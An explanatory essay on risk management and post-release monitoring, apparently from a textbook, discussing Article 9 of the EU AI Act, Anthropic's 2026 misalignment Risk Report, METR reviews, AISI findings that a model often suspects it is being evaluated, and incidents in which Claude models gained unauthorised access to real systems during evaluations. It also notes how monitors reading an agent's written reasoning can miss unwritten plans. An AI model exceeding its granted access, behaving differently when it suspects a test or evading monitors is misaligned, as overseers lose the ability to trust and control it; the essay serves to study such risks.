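Article 9 of the EU's AI Act will require providers of high-risk systems to manage risk throughout a system's life. They must identify known and reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, estimate them under intended use and foreseeable misuse, and take suitable measures to address them. They must also judge that the remaining risk is acceptable, both for each hazard and for the system as a whole. The Article gives no number for "acceptable", so a provider has to set and defend its own standard.

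Article 9 requires providers to first eliminate or reduce risks through design, as far as technically feasible. They must then add suitable controls for risks they can't eliminate, and give deployers information and, where appropriate, training. If the shop's ranking were a high-risk system, the shop would still have to hide buyers' addresses even if it published a warning about bribed answers.

The requirement to judge the overall risk matters because small risks add up. Ten hazards that each affect 0.3% of customers may look acceptable one at a time, but together they can affect up to 3%. However, Article 9 covers only risks that the provider can reasonably reduce through design or technical information, so a serious risk that nobody knows how to reduce may fall outside it. A team that wants a complete total should include that risk anyway.

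### Anthropic's claim that misalignment risk was low

In August 2026, Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophic harm from its models' misalignment as low, up from very low in February. Misalignment means that a model pursues aims its developers did not intend, for example by sabotaging safety research or copying itself to outside computers. The assessment covered the period up to 15 July 2026 and focused on Claude Mythos 5 and an unreleased model called Model 2.

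The goal is for the models not to cause a catastrophe through misalignment, but no one can verify this in advance. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) replaces the goal with an argument made of eight main claims. In outline, the argument covers both misalignment that Anthropic already knows about and misalignment it might have missed. For each kind, it covers how likely the misalignment is, how much harm it could do, and whether safeguards would stop it. This resembles the shop's fault tree, but most of the estimates are words such as "unlikely" instead of numbers.

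Much of the argument depends on the claim that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning the ability to deliberately undermine the methods Anthropic uses to monitor and test them. Finding little evidence of serious misalignment is much less reassuring if the models have this ability. Anthropic lists four limitations, and each seems like a possible reason to doubt the argument.

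| Assumption | Limitation that Anthropic states | When to check it again |
|---|---|---|
| Models can't secretly defeat oversight | Their covert capabilities may be stronger than Anthropic believes | With each more capable model |
| Earlier models are a good guide to new ones | Capabilities and tendencies may change suddenly with scale | With each large increase in scale or change in training |
| Tests show how models behave in use | Models may recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes | Whenever models voice suspicion more often |
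| Anthropic would find misalignment that appears only in some contexts | Some forms may be harder to find and more harmful than expected | Whenever models get new tasks or access |

A shared assumption can make a product of small numbers misleading. Suppose an argument has three safeguards, each with a 10% chance of failing independently, so that all three fail together with a probability of 0.1%. Now suppose there is a 5% chance that the model has strong covert capabilities, and that each safeguard would then fail 80% of the time. The probability that all three fail is

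0.95 × 0.1³ + 0.05 × 0.8³ ≈ 2.7%

or about 27 times the original estimate. These numbers are invented and say nothing about Anthropic's models, but they show why the claim about covert capabilities deserves more scrutiny than the others.

METR, which evaluates AI models and their risks, examined the argument in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) gave their best guess that the risk was indeed low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They put less weight on Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training, and called the report "far from adequate" for confidently ruling out misalignment. They also doubted that Anthropic's methods would have revealed a higher risk if there had been one. Examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version led them to think its monitoring was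 weaker than the public evidence suggested.

The review was fairly light and used only Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review, but Jurkovic and colleagues say that it made no redactions and that their conclusions did not change. Their agreement therefore provides some independent support for the "low" rating, but much less for the argument behind it.

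It also matters because the assumption of limited capability stops holding as models improve. Better safeguards could remain useful for the next model, whereas a model's inability to do something is evidence only about that model and weaker ones. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, reported in November that capabilities relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure. A developer may therefore find out late that the assumption no longer holds.

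METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) concerns a different danger, that AI could speed up AI research too much. METR had far more access for this review, including extensive non-public data. It agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought it plausible that these models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

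The assumption about tests has also become weaker. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2, a later model, and found that in 96% of cases it considered whether it might be in an alignment evaluation. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) warns that several properties that let people monitor AI systems are weakening.

Suppose a model behaves well in 1,000 tests but suspects a test in 960 of them. If suspicion doesn't affect its behaviour, the 95% upper bound on its rate of bad behaviour is about 0.3%. If the model would behave well whenever it suspects a test, only the other 40 tests are informative, and the bound rises to about 7%. A model can suspect a test without acting on the suspicion, so the right bound may be much closer to 0.3%. Developers need separate evidence to show that it is, such as tests the model doesn't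 suspect or records of its behaviour in ordinary use.

Such records are also limited because months can pass before a company learns of an incident. In an earlier review, of Claude Opus 4.6, METR (2026) based its confidence partly on weeks of public use without major incidents. In August, Anthropic discovered that in January an early version of the same model had gained unauthorised access to a real outside system. This happened during a cybersecurity evaluation, not in public use, so it does not contradict METR's evidence.

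### Monitoring assumptions after release

A team that releases a system should give each important assumption a measurement, a trigger and a person who has to act on it. Without a trigger agreed in advance, people can explain away each bad result as it arrives. For the shop, part of the plan could look like this:

| Assumption | What the shop checks | Trigger |
|---|---|---|
| The filter catches 80% of fakes | Staff plant 100 fake reviews each month, then remove any that get through | The filter catches fewer than 70 |
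| The filter runs on every listing | A program compares the listings filtered with the listings on sale | Any listing is missing |
| Old reviews describe the current product | Suppliers report changes to materials or parts | Any change that could affect quality |
| Returns repair 90% of cases | Staff phone customers who bought from misleading listings | Fewer than 80% got their money back |

The filter's threshold of 70 catches out of 100 allows for chance variation. If the filter really catches 80% of such fakes, it will fall below the threshold in only about 0.6% of months. If its true rate has fallen to 60%, the check will raise an alarm about 97% of the time. A threshold of 79 would detect smaller declines but would cause false alarms in more than a third of months, and staff would soon learn to ignore them.

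Most alarms call for a repair and not a new promise. If the filter stops working, the shop can fix it and keep its requirement. Revising the requirement is appropriate in more serious cases:

- The estimated probability of success stays below the required one, and the shop can't afford a response that would close the gap.
- Something happens that the designers had assumed was impossible, such as a seller obtaining the list of buyers the shop is about to survey.
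- The system or its use changes so much that the old evidence no longer applies. A new ranking model or a new type of product could both have this effect.

Some assumptions should also expire on a fixed date, because the absence of an alarm may mean only that nobody has looked. The shop could repeat its phone survey every September and, if it misses one, stop using the previous year's result. Cailliau and van Lamsweerde also recommend maintaining links between the obstacles designers have chosen to tolerate and monitors in the running system. The system can then switch to another configuration if an obstacle becomes too frequent. For example, the shop could accept stale reviews on slow-selling products but automatically hide those products' ratings if complaints exceed a limit.

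A new model or a new permission, such as internet access, should trigger a review even if no monitor has raised an alarm. With a new permission, an action that was harmless in isolation may become harmful. After an incident, AI developers should check every argument that relied on the failed assumption, not just the system where the incident happened.

### Monitors are proxies too

All these checks have the same weakness as the proxy they protect. Staff can only plant the kinds of fake reviews they can think of, and real sellers may use better ones. A customer who says she got her money back may still regret the hours she lost. If the shop needs a monitor for every proxy, it also seems to need one for every monitor, without end.

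Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) shows that the problem occurs in practice. Claude models gained unauthorised access to real systems during evaluations. Testers had told them they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the internet. To find out how often this had happened, Anthropic used an AI agent to search about 141,000 transcripts, and reported three incidents in July. The search missed a set of transcripts that also involved internet access. Anthropic came across them in August while gathering material for METR, and they contained a fourth incident.

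Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and had Claude review the 9.2 million that this search flagged. The review found the same four incidents and no others of similar or worse severity.

Finding the four known incidents again is a sensible test of the search, but a search that detects each incident only half the time would still find all four about 6% of the time. The four also came from evaluations by the same partner, so they may have been unusually alike, and Anthropic already knew what they looked like. The search is good evidence that such incidents were rare, but weaker evidence that there were no incidents of a different kind, because the first stage discarded about 98% of transcripts before Claude reviewed any.

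The best reply to the objection is that a monitor doesn't have to be perfect, as long as its errors differ from those of the system and the other monitors. Two monitors that each miss 20% of problems will both miss only 4% if their errors are independent, but may both miss the full 20% if they share a blind spot. AI agents' monitors could easily share one because, as AISI describes, developers typically have one model review another's actions and written reasoning. A second reviewer that reads the same reasoning adds little protection against a plan the agent never wrote down. Occasional searches by people, or records from the network, would add more protection.

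Developers also need to keep at least one measure out of training, because adjusting a system until a monitor stops raising alarms turns that monitor into a target. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, notes that companies report results on alignment benchmarks, but it is hard to tell whether training just taught the models to game them.

The reply works well for the shop because the last monitor in the chain, the phone survey, measures something close to the goal, so the shop can use it to correct its cheaper measures. The reply is less convincing for misalignment. Cotra argues that nobody has a settled method for measuring whether a powerful AI system might try to undermine human control, and that it is hard to put a confident limit on the risk even a few months ahead. Developers can still compare imperfect monitors, but they have no trusted measurement to correct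 them with. Any rating of "low" should therefore come with a list of the models it covers and an expiry date.
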